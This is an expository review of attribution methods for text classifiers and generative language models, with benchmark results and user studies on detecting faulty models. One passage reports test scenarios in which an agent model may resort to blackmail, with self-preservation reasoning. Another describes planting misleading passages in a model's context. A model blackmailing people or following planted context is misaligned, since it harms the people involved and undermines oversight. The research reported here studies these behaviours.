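A year later, another test produced a different winner. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) replaced tokens with an unknown-word token, starting with the highest scores, until the classifier changed its decision. For BERT on long film reviews, this took 10% of the tokens with Kernel SHAP, 39% with integrated gradients, 46% with plain gradients and 58% with random scores. Kernel SHAP needed the fewest replacements for all four networks on all four datasets. The study did not include LIME or occlusion. The previous study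 also tested BERT classifiers by removing words from their inputs, but found that gradients beat Shapley values.

The 2021 study then gave the classifiers' final layers random weights and ran the test again. The explanations still beat random scores, and SHAP needed only about half as many replacements. The study takes this as a reason to doubt the measure. But a classifier with random final layers still computes some function of the words, and a method that queries it can find out which words change the output. The result supports only the weaker conclusion that a high score on this test is no sign that the model has learned anything sensible.

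A second check compared trained classifiers that differed only in the initial weights of their final layers. The classifiers gave the same label to most texts, and for those texts the study compared the top 25% of tokens in each explanation. The average overlap for SHAP was 65 on a scale where 100 means identical lists, which corresponds to about 16 shared tokens in two lists of 20. The overlap fell to 29 when a trained classifier was compared with one whose final layers were random. For plain gradients, the overlap was 68 between trained classifiers and 69 between a trained and a random one, so the gradient explanations hardly reflected the training of these layers. The study calls the trained classifiers almost functionally equivalent, but two models can give the same label with different probabilities and for different reasons, so some of the differences between their explanations may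 reflect real differences between the models.

Disagreement between methods is equally hard to interpret. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* points out that we should expect methods that define importance differently to disagree, though most of them claim to find the words that matter most for the prediction. The different scores for "dull" are an example. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, since LIME and SHAP both rank "food" first for trees A and B, even though deleting it affects the two trees differently.

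### Comparisons on newer models

Some recent tests remove words only partially. A soft test rescales the attribution scores to lie between 0 and 1, keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, and measures how much the model's output changes. The aim is to use all the scores and to avoid texts that contain only a short list of words.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a serious flaw in this procedure. A method with high average scores keeps more words, and keeping more words preserves the output better. On long film reviews with Llama 3.1, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 for soft sufficiency, where higher is better. Three common gradient methods kept about 20 words and got 0.087 to 0.089.

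Their correction makes every method keep the same share of the words. For a text of m words with scores s<sub>i</sub>, they choose a power α so that

(1/m) × Σ s<sub>i</sub><sup>α</sup> = π

where π is the share to keep. Squaring scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, for example, lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.34 without changing their order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

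The study applied the corrected test to Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on three classification tasks and two text-generation tasks. Random scores now had the lowest average sufficiency for both models, as they should, and no method was clearly the best. The comprehensiveness results were less reassuring, since random scores ranked first of nine methods for one model and second for the other on short film reviews. The study doesn't include LIME, SHAP or occlusion. The most similar methods it tests are ReAGent, which replaces tokens with another language model's suggestions, and Value Zeroing, which blanks out a token's representation inside the network.

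*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested LIME and SHAP, among other methods, on film reviews with a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa classifier. DeepLIFT, which is related to the gradient methods, did best on faithfulness, and SHAP did best on plausibility. DeepLIFT's lead was clearest on soft tests without Huang and Chan's correction, so it may partly reflect how many words each method's scores led the tests to keep.

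Shilpika and colleagues tested LIME, occlusion, ReAGent, gradient times input and Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP that averages gradients and so requires the weights. They used six language models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters and seven prompts, and applied infidelity, a normalised deletion curve, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They also tested a score of their own, which is the logarithm of

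P(response given the prompt) / P(response given the prompt with one token unknown)

This is occlusion with conditional replacement, using the model's own probabilities for the missing token. They report that their score did better than the others or came close in most cases, and they do not rank the other five methods. Seven prompts are too few to support a general ranking. The deletion test also replaced tokens instead of deleting them, which may favour a score based on replacement.

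When the output is generated text rather than a probability, how the change in output is measured can also affect the result. Rezaee and colleagues tested explanations of generated biographies by changing the input and comparing the new output with the original sentence. A version of LIME and a simple string-matching method both did better on a measure of text similarity. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this to words that the selected sentences share with the output, but shared words are not evidence that those sentences influenced the model.

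These comparisons don't support a consistent ranking of LIME, SHAP and occlusion. Only Atanasova and colleagues ranked all three, and their ranking changed with the task and the network. The best evidence for LIME comes from the test with planted tokens, in a study that left out SHAP, and the best evidence for SHAP comes from the word-replacement test, in a study that left out LIME. A user who has to choose can run the *ICE* procedure on the model in question. With two removal rules and 50 random sets, testing the first method takes 104 queries per text on top of those needed for the explanation. Each further method takes only two more, because the random sets can be reused. The result will apply to that model, task and prompt, and the results from *ICE* give little reason to expect it to hold for others.

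## Attribution for generative language models

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP all use the probability that a classifier returns for each altered text. A generative language model returns a written reply instead, so the user must first decide how to measure a change in the reply. Attribution is also harder because the same prompt can produce different replies, a prompt can be thousands of words long, and a company that sells access may charge for every query and return only text.

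### Turning a reply into a number

One solution is to keep the original reply fixed and measure how probable the model finds it after each change to the prompt. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If the original reply R has the tokens r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>n</sub>, its log-probability given the prompt x is

log p(R | x) = Σ<sub>t</sub> log p(r<sub>t</sub> | x, r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>t−1</sub>)

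A program can score the original reply under an altered prompt without generating new text. It gives the model the altered prompt followed by the original reply and adds up the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens. It can also score a single statement in the reply by adding up only that statement's tokens, with the earlier part of the reply left in place.

The sum of the tokens' log-probabilities depends heavily on the length of the reply. If the probability of every token in a 50-token reply falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the whole reply becomes about 360 times less probable, but the average log-probability per token falls by only 0.12. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses the average.

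*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) explains one token of the reply at a time. It replaces a random 30% of the preceding tokens with suggestions from RoBERTa and measures the change in the target token's probability. If the probability falls, the replaced tokens' scores go up and the others' go down. It repeats these steps until the model ranks the target token among its top three choices even with the lowest-scoring 70% of tokens replaced. A 200-token reply therefore produces 200 lists of scores. The method rescales each list to positive numbers that add up to 1, so it cannot show that a word made the target token less likely.

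A second kind of target score measures how similar the model's reply to the altered prompt is to its original reply. A third is a yes/no judgement, such as whether the new reply gives the same answer.

These targets can rank the parts of a prompt differently. Suppose a prompt asks when a product launch is and contains the four sentences "The launch was planned for Monday", "It has moved to Tuesday", "Maria confirmed the new date" and "Answer in one short sentence". The model replies "The launch is on Tuesday." The figures in this table are invented:

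| Sentence removed | New reply | Probability of the original reply | Similarity | Same day? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The launch is on Tuesday. | 0.60 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Maria confirmed the new date | The launch is on Tuesday. | 0.40 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Answer in one short sentence | A paragraph that gives Tuesday as the date | 0.02 | 0.7 | Yes |
| It has moved to Tuesday | The launch is on Monday. | 0.01 | 0.9 | No |

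Similarity ranks the instruction about length highest, because removing it changes most of the wording, while getting the day wrong changes only one word. The yes/no judgement assigns importance only to the sentence that determines the day. The probability reflects the influence of all three sentences, including Maria's confirmation, but doesn't separate effects on the answer's content from effects on its style. The yes/no judgement is therefore better for checking facts, and the probability is better for explaining why the model produced these exact words.

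Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several targets on summaries written by a model with 306 million parameters. They ranked the parts of each input using one target, removed the top-ranked parts, and measured the effect with another. Log-probability did well on all three measures, so they recommend it when it is available. The closest substitute they found was BERTScore, which measures the similarity of two texts using BERT's representations of their words.

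### When the same prompt gives different replies

Language models usually draw each token at random from the probabilities they compute. The probability of a fixed reply doesn't depend on these draws, but similarity scores and yes/no judgements do.

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, worked out which properties of Shapley values survive this randomness. They consider whether the scores add up to u(D) − u(∅), whether parts of the prompt with identical effects get equal scores, and whether a part with no effect scores zero:

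| Method | Scores add up | Identical effects, equal scores | No effect, zero score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, with each output stored and reused | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values, with a new output each time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values within a sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Occlusion | No | Yes | Yes |

A prompt with two sentences, A and B, shows why new outputs break the first property. Let the target score be 0.2 with neither sentence, 0.6 with A alone, 0.4 with B alone and 1.0 with both. The Shapley values are 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, which add up to 0.8, the difference between the scores with both sentences and with neither. The score for A alone is used twice, once to calculate A's value and once to calculate B's. If the program queries the model again when calculating B's value and gets 0.5 instead of 0.6, B's value becomes 0.35 and the total becomes 0.85.

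Averaging several replies for each kept set makes the scores more stable, but Naudot and colleagues point out that it does not restore the exact total, because two averages for the same kept set can still differ. Storing and reusing each average does restore the total, but they warn that stored outputs can make the model seem less random than it is in use.

The guarantee in the last column of the table applies only if the observed score is exactly the same with and without a sentence. When replies are random, this rarely happens even if the model ignores the sentence, so an irrelevant sentence will usually get a small non-zero score. Storing outputs doesn't prevent this, because the prompts with and without the sentence are different kept sets, each with its own random reply. To tell a small effect from noise, a user has to sample several replies and check how much the score varies.

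The sliding-window method computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring parts at a time, keeps everything outside the window in place, and averages the results for each part. Suppose a comment reads "For my channel" and the tree from the YouTube example classifies it as spam only if "For" and "my" are both present. If the window is two words wide, "For" and "my" each get 0.41 in the first position. In the second position, the window covers "my" and "channel", so "For" is always present and "my" gets 0.82. "My" therefore averages 0.615, while "For" stays at 0.41, although the two words play identical roles. The scores add up to 1.025 instead of 0.82.

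Naudot and colleagues tested these methods on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, asking it for a diagnosis from lists of four to ten symptoms. For ten symptoms, storing outputs reduces the number of queries from 10,240 to 1,024. Shapley values computed from stored outputs agreed most consistently with those computed from new outputs as the number of symptoms varied, while occlusion's agreement fluctuated a lot. These results are limited evidence about accuracy, because the reference values were themselves random and the experiment used only one model.

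### Long prompts and what they cost

Most methods for long prompts score sentences or passages instead of words, which greatly reduces the number of queries. Take a prompt of 2,000 words in 100 sentences, and a reply of 200 words. Suppose the provider charges $2 per million words read and $10 per million words written. A query with nearly the full prompt then costs $0.004 for reading and $0.002 for writing, or $0.006 in total:

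| Method | Queries, by word | Cost | Queries, by sentence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2,001 | $12 | 101 | $0.61 |
| Linear surrogate, ten altered prompts per unit | 20,001 | $120 | 1,001 | $6 |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | 199,902 | $800 | 9,902 | $40 |

Each Shapley query takes less compute because it contains, on average, half the prompt. These figures assume one reply per altered prompt, so averaging over ten would require ten times as many replies.

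MExGen, a framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, scores sentences first, then divides the most important ones into phrases or words and leaves the rest whole. With occlusion, scoring the 100 sentences and then the 60 words of the top three takes 161 queries and costs about $0.97. Like other methods that start with large units, MExGen can miss two sentences that repeat the same fact.

MExGen also includes a modified version of LIME that limits the number of altered prompts to a multiple of the number of units, for example ten per unit. It removes only a few units at a time, so the altered prompts stay closer to the original than LIME's, which can be missing almost all of the text.

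Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, need even fewer queries. Their method explains which sentences in a set of documents led the model to make a statement:

1. Keep or delete each sentence at random, with equal chances.
2. Measure the probability of the original statement and convert it to log-odds.
3. Fit a linear surrogate with the Lasso, which sets many coefficients to zero. The remaining coefficients are the attribution scores.

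In one example, 32 altered contexts were enough to score 98 sentences, whereas an ordinary linear fit would need at least 99 contexts. The Lasso can work with fewer because usually only a handful of sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found this by counting the sentences whose removal changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more. If a statement depended a little on each of the 98 sentences, 32 results would not be enough to identify their separate effects.

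For the 2,000-word prompt, 32 altered contexts would cost about eight cents, since they contain half the sentences on average and the model processes the original reply as input instead of generating a new one. But this requires an interface that returns the probability of a reply the user supplies.

The method was tested on article summaries and two kinds of question answering, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the smaller Phi-3-mini. With 32 altered versions of the context, it matched or beat occlusion, gradients, attention and a measure of text similarity. Attention did almost as well for Llama but poorly for Phi.

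Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sentences that cause a model's statement from sentences that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, a tool that cites supporting sentences may find none, while their method should identify the misread sentence. A high attribution score is therefore not evidence that the statement is true. To check a statement, they give the model only the top-scored sentences and ask whether the statement follows from them. This identified wrong answers better than giving the model the whole context.

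*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches for the K passages most responsible for an output. It divides the context into groups, scores each group, keeps the K highest-scoring groups, splits those in half, and repeats until every group is a single passage. With 200 passages and K = 5, it starts with eight groups of 25 and finishes after six rounds. If each round uses five random orders to estimate Shapley values, the search takes at most 272 queries, compared with 997 for scoring the passages directly. The prompts also get shorter as the search discards groups.

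They also change the Shapley estimate by averaging only the largest changes a passage makes, for example the top 20%, instead of all of them. Suppose one passage says that Alice is taller than Bob and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie. Each passage helps the model conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie only if the other is already present, so a full average gives each half of the effect, while averaging the largest changes gives each the full effect. For "dull, boring, tedious", this method would give each word 0.4, for a total of 1.2. The scores no longer divide up the output, but someone looking for the source of an error mainly needs the ranking.

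Wang and colleagues tested the method by planting passages that caused wrong answers. On questions that require several facts, 94% of the passages it returned were planted, compared with 72% for the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues and 17% for occlusion. Occlusion probably did badly because each misleading instruction appeared five times, so removing one copy changed little. Repetition also hurts a surrogate fitted to random halves of the context. If any one of the five copies is enough to cause the wrong answer, a given copy makes a difference only when the other four are missing, which happens in one context out of 16.

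However, a much simpler method also reached 94% on this test. It gives the model one passage at a time and measures the probability of the wrong answer, which took 4 seconds per question instead of 404. On another test, with false documents planted among search results, the full method reached 89% and the simple one 87%. Each planted passage could generally cause the wrong answer on its own, so these tests give little evidence about cases where two passages jointly cause the wrong answer, which are the main reason to use the slower method.

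Wang and colleagues prove that if an output appears only when all of a certain set of passages are present, or whenever any of them is present, exact Shapley values with a yes/no target will find the whole set, as long as K is large enough. The proof does not cover mixtures of the two, such as one passage that is sufficient alone and two others that are sufficient only together.

### When the interface returns only text

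If an interface reports probabilities only for the tokens the model writes, it cannot be used to score a fixed reply, because the model may write a different reply after the prompt changes. Wang and colleagues instead measure how many word sequences the new reply shares with the original, and report that their search still works.

The method of Rauba and colleagues compares whole sets of replies. It replaces a word with a synonym, samples 40 replies to the original prompt and 40 to the altered one, and turns each reply into an embedding. The word's score is the energy distance between the two sets:

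E = 2A − B − C

A is the average distance between replies to different prompts, and B and C are the average distances between replies to the same prompt. If the synonym has no effect, the three averages should be about equal and E should be close to zero. A permutation test then shuffles the 80 replies between the two sets 500 times and counts how often E is at least as large by chance. The final score is an average over several synonyms.

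This deals with randomness better than comparing single replies, but it is expensive. With three synonyms for every word, the 2,000-word prompt would need 240,040 replies, which would cost about $1,440 at the prices above. It also measures how sensitive the model is to the choice of wording, rather than the effect of removing a word. A high score is useful to an auditor looking for arbitrary behaviour, but a low score does not show that the word was unimportant. If replacing "accused" with "charged" leaves the replies unchanged, "accused" scores near zero even when the answer depends entirely on the accusation.

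In a clinical example from Rauba and colleagues, none of the five top-ranked words had a statistically significant effect. They also compared seven models on the same prompt. The correlation between GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's word rankings was only 0.14 (1 means identical rankings), although they describe the two models as relatively similar. This is a reason not to explain a closed model by testing a different one. Liu and colleagues used small models as substitutes for large ones to save computation, and likewise found that the smaller substitutes gave less faithful scores.

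In August 2026, Rezaee and colleagues described a method that queries the target model only during training. They collect prompts and replies from the model and train a surrogate to give real pairs a low number, called an energy, and mismatched pairs a high one. They then train a second network to pick prompt sentences so that those picked have low energy when paired with a chosen sentence of the reply, and the rest have high energy. Training takes 20,000 queries, while their version of LIME takes 1,000 per prompt, so the trained network uses fewer queries in total for more than 20 prompts.

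They tested faithfulness on biographies written from lists of facts. The test prompts the model once with only the chosen facts and once without them, and measures how much of the original sentence each version preserves. The table shows the difference between the two for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with three ways of measuring what is preserved. Higher is better:

| Method | Meaning, judged by an entailment model | Text similarity | Log-probability |
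|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Trained surrogate | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

The entailment model judges whether the new text implies the original sentence. LIME did better than the trained surrogate on all three measures, so the surrogate's advantage is that it needs less computation. The ranking depends on the measure, as string matching was far ahead on log-probability but behind both LIME and the surrogate on meaning.

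By the entailment measure, Rezaee and colleagues' claim that their method beats models' explanations of their own replies holds for Llama but not for Gemma 2. When asked to score the facts itself, Llama got 0.066, while Gemma 2 got 0.289, higher than the surrogate's 0.228. A more basic limitation is that the surrogate mainly learns which prompts and replies tend to go together, and a fact can match a sentence closely without having caused the model to write it.

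None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026. Rezaee and colleagues used the closed GPT-4o mini in some tests, but tested faithfulness only on open models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Zhao and Shan tested models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested models with up to 20 billion. Wang and colleagues included a 70-billion-parameter Llama and GPT-4o mini, but ran most of their tests on an 8-billion-parameter model. Rauba and colleagues used 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The methods can run on newer models, but these results don't show how accurate they would be on them.

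### Scoring the steps of a model's reasoning

Many language models write a chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning becomes part of the model's input for the text that follows, so attribution methods can score its sentences like those of a prompt. Deleting a reasoning sentence works badly, because later sentences may refer to it or repeat its result.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model write the replacement. To score a sentence S, they do the following:

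1. Return to the point just before S and let the model continue 100 times. Each continuation has a new sentence T in place of S, followed by new reasoning and a final answer A′.
2. Discard the continuations in which T means nearly the same as S.
3. Let the model continue 100 times from just after S, which gives a second set of answers A.
4. Measure how much the two sets of answers differ:

importance of S = D<sub>KL</sub>[p(A′ | T differs from S) ‖ p(A)]

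D<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. If the model answers correctly 90% of the time after S and 50% of the time after the alternatives, and its wrong answer is always the same, the importance is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

In resampling, the model writes every continuation itself, which avoids the fragments and mismatched sentences that deletion produces. The score also includes the effect of sentence S on everything that follows it. Deletion keeps the later sentences fixed, so it misses any effect S has through them. For example, if S is a decision to check the answer by another method, and the later sentences carry out the check, deleting S may change nothing. Resampling can show that the model would often not have made the check without S.

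Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with stopping the model after each sentence and forcing it to answer immediately. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten hard mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The forced answers changed most after sentences that carried out calculations. With resampling, the most important sentences were those that made a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step. Bogdan and colleagues argue that an earlier plan determines many of the calculations. Forcing an answer assigns little importance to the plan, because the plan's effect appears only after the model has done the calculation.

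They also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time, which requires access to its weights, and measured the direct effect on later sentences. The correlation between these effects and those measured by resampling averaged only 0.20, but rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. This is consistent with resampling also measuring indirect effects, though random variation in the samples would lower the correlation too.

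Resampling needs no access to the weights, but the interface must let the user supply the beginning of the model's reasoning. It also takes a lot of computation. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so generating 100 continuations for every sentence of an average solution would take 14,400 continuations and about 30 million tokens.

Redundancy is still a problem, because the model may make the same point again a few sentences after its removal. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample until the content no longer appears in the rest of the reasoning. For each sentence, they measure how many attempts it takes to remove the content and how the output changes once it is gone. In test scenarios where a model acting as an agent may resort to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had only a small effect on whether it did so. Macar and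 colleagues also found that inserting text the model had not written had smaller and less stable effects than choosing among the model's own continuations.

Some reasoning comes after the model has in effect settled on an answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer after each step, which requires access to the model's output scores. The probability often jumped to a high value in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and stayed there. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy, which is good evidence that the later steps were not needed. Like forced answers, though, this measure would understate the importance of an early plan whose effect appears only later.

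## Whether attributions help people find models that fail on new data

A classifier can do well on test data and still fail in use because the new data differ from its training data, a difference called distribution shift. Developers usually take the test data from the same source as the training data, so both contain the same misleading patterns and test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that explanations can reveal it before anyone collects new data, because a person who sees that a decision depends on words unrelated to the subject can predict that the classifier will fail elsewhere.

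### The newsgroups classifier

The LIME paper's main evidence comes from 20 newsgroups, a widely used collection of posts from online discussion groups. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, was trained to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94.0% of held-out posts correctly. But when LIME explained one of its decisions, the words listed as influencing it included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting", which is part of the message header, occurs in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts are in the atheism class. Removing the headers doesn't solve the problem, because the classifier then relies on the names of people who posted often.

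Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject to see how the classifier would do on new data. They compared it with a second classifier, trained on a cleaned version of the posts from which they had removed many of the misleading words by hand:

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

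Giving the same answer every time would score 50% on the web pages, so the original classifier had learned little that applied to them. Anyone choosing by accuracy on the posts would still have picked it. The cleaned classifier also scored almost 20 points lower on the web pages than on the posts, so the words removed by hand were only part of the difference between the two kinds of text.

Ribeiro's blog post *LIME* describes the same fault in a random forest with 92.4% accuracy. The forest gave one message a 0.57 probability of "atheism", and LIME scored the header words "Host" and "NNTP" at 0.14 and 0.12. If the scores are right, deleting these two suspicious words should lower the probability to 0.31, and the blog post reports a result close to that. This check takes one query to the model.

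### Choosing and repairing a classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues then asked crowd workers with basic knowledge of religion but no machine learning expertise which of the two classifiers would do better in the real world. Each worker saw six documents, with up to six important words per document for each classifier. The words came either from LIME or from a greedy method similar to occlusion, which keeps removing the most influential word until the decision changes.

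The documents were either a random selection or the result of a procedure called submodular pick. This procedure first gives each word j an overall importance

I<sub>j</sub> = √(Σ<sub>i</sub> |W<sub>ij</sub>|)

where W<sub>ij</sub> is the word's LIME score in document i. It then looks for a small set of documents whose explanations cover as much importance as possible, counting each word once. If the scores of "Posting" add up to 9 and those of "Bible" to 4, their importances are 3 and 2. Two documents that both list only "Posting" cover 3, while a pair that lists both words covers 5. The procedure avoids showing the same pattern repeatedly, but with only six documents it can leave out a fault that affects few texts.

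Each of the four settings had 100 workers, who were good at identifying the cleaned classifier in all four. LIME did better than the greedy method, and submodular pick did better than random selection. However, no group saw the documents without explanations, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the explanations helped. The workers also had an advantage over a real user, because the experimenters had already found the fault and built a classifier without it, which made the strange words stand out in the side-by-side comparison.

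In a second experiment, workers tried to repair the original classifier. Ten people each read ten explanations of ten words and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without those words, once for each person, and showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more people. After a third round they had 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers did not know about these pages. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. With submodular pick, the workers removed an average of 200 words, of which at least half of the workers agreed on 174.

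This is the better evidence of the two because it measures accuracy on new data before and after people act on the explanations. Acting on them helps when a misleading word looks irrelevant. A worker would delete "Posting" but probably not "church", even if "church" predicted the wrong class on the web pages.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested this idea with simulated users. They added ten artificial features to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test data it appeared in 10% of both. They then trained pairs of random forests with almost identical validation accuracy but test accuracies at least five percentage points apart. A simulated user who distrusted every artificial feature in the explanations picked the better forest more often with LIME than with the greedy method. The explanations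 therefore contained the necessary information, but the simulated user could recognise every artificial feature, which is the hard part for a real user.

### Huskies and wolves

The best-known test of LIME uses photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations:

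| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cause | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, since an increase from 12 to 25 is large. But the students were also seeing the pictures and answering the same questions for a second time, and there was no control group to show how many would have noticed the snow anyway. Seventeen of the 27 distrusted the classifier from the start. The experiment also didn't include a reliable classifier, so it can't show whether explanations make people suspicious of bad models in particular or of any model.

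### Predicting what a text model will do

A person who understands what a model relies on should be able to predict its outputs on new texts. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates, a classifier of film reviews and a classifier that predicts income from tabular data. They compared LIME with four other kinds of explanation, in two tests:

- In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. They studied the same 16 examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions.
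- In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. They did this first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction.

Half of the model's predictions in the tests were wrong, so students could not succeed by guessing the true label. The study also compared each student's answers before and after they saw the explanations. The experiment in which crowd workers chose between the two newsgroups classifiers had no such baseline.

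On film reviews, students were right 62.7% of the time without explanations, and LIME raised this by 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −8.6 to +10.6). None of the other four methods had a clear effect on text. On the income data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points (2.4 to 20.1), the only significant result among the ten combinations of method and dataset. If no method had any effect and the ten results were independent, there would be about a 13% chance of at least one result this strong.

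The interval for text is wide enough to include a useful benefit, so the study doesn't show that LIME fails on text. One of its examples shows how an explanation can mislead. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model classified it as negative. LIME had given each of its five listed words a score smaller than 0.04, so even deleting all five should have lowered the surrogate's prediction by less than 0.2, and the explanation gave no sign that the edit would reverse the decision. LIME had measured the effects of deleting words from the original, which reveals little about the effect of adding "devoid". Distribution shift poses the same problem on a larger scale, because new texts contain words that the explained texts did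 not.

Students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. LIME had the highest average rating for text, 4.78 out of 7, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students were more often right when they rated an explanation highly. High ratings from users are therefore weak evidence that an explanation helps them.

### Faults that nobody suspects

In the newsgroups and husky experiments, the experimenters knew the fault and showed people examples that contained it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied users who did not know what to look for. They trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding one of these signals to an image from another class changed its prediction to the class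 linked to that signal more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about misleading signals. SmoothGrad is a gradient method, TCAV measures how much a named concept such as stripes affects a decision, and influence functions list the training images that mattered most. The table gives the median answers:

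| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning. This is fair if the aim is to keep a faulty model out of use. However, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating for the faulty model from 4 to 3 and left it at 4 for the sound one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown faults.

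An unsuspected fault is hard to find because an attribution method can highlight a signal only in inputs that contain it. It cannot highlight a hospital tag on an image without one, and a user who happens to inspect only posts without "Posting" will never see that word in an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues advise confirming a suspicion by explaining inputs that contain the suspected signal, with the class linked to that signal as the target.

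They also found that the gradient methods often gave false alarms, highlighting the signal when it was added to inputs for a model without the fault. For the tag, the similarity between these explanations and a perfect picture of the fault ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) extends this kind of test to text and tables by adding a feature at test time that the model never learned to use.

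Adebayo and colleagues tested only images and did not include LIME, SHAP or occlusion. Their argument about unseen signals applies to any method that explains one input at a time. The false alarms may not occur with these three methods on text, because deleting a word that a classifier does not use leaves its output unchanged.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, search for unsuspected faults without using attributions. Their system works in four steps:

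1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that checks whether a text has the pattern.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the training data.
3. The system checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often on texts that have the pattern but a different true label.
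4. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and the system measures how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

The method was tested on classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The final step confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, so a pattern in the training data does not always become a fault in the model. On film reviews, it confirmed none. The method can miss patterns that the language model does not suggest, and it needs labelled training data, which a customer who can only query the model lacks. But it tests each suspected pattern on many texts, so it doesn't depend on a person noticing an odd word in a few explanations.

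### User studies from 2026

Recent user studies mostly test explanations written by language models. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), people judged whether reviews were fake and rated written explanations higher than highlighted words on all six scales, including trust and support for decisions. However, ratings did not predict usefulness in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

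Studies that measure decisions are less encouraging. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that written explanations made people follow an AI's predictions more often but did not make their decisions more accurate on average. It also cites a 2022 meta-analysis which found that explanations based on features or rules often had no benefit over showing the AI's prediction alone. Explanations that increase reliance without improving judgement are harmful to someone deciding whether a model will fail on new data.

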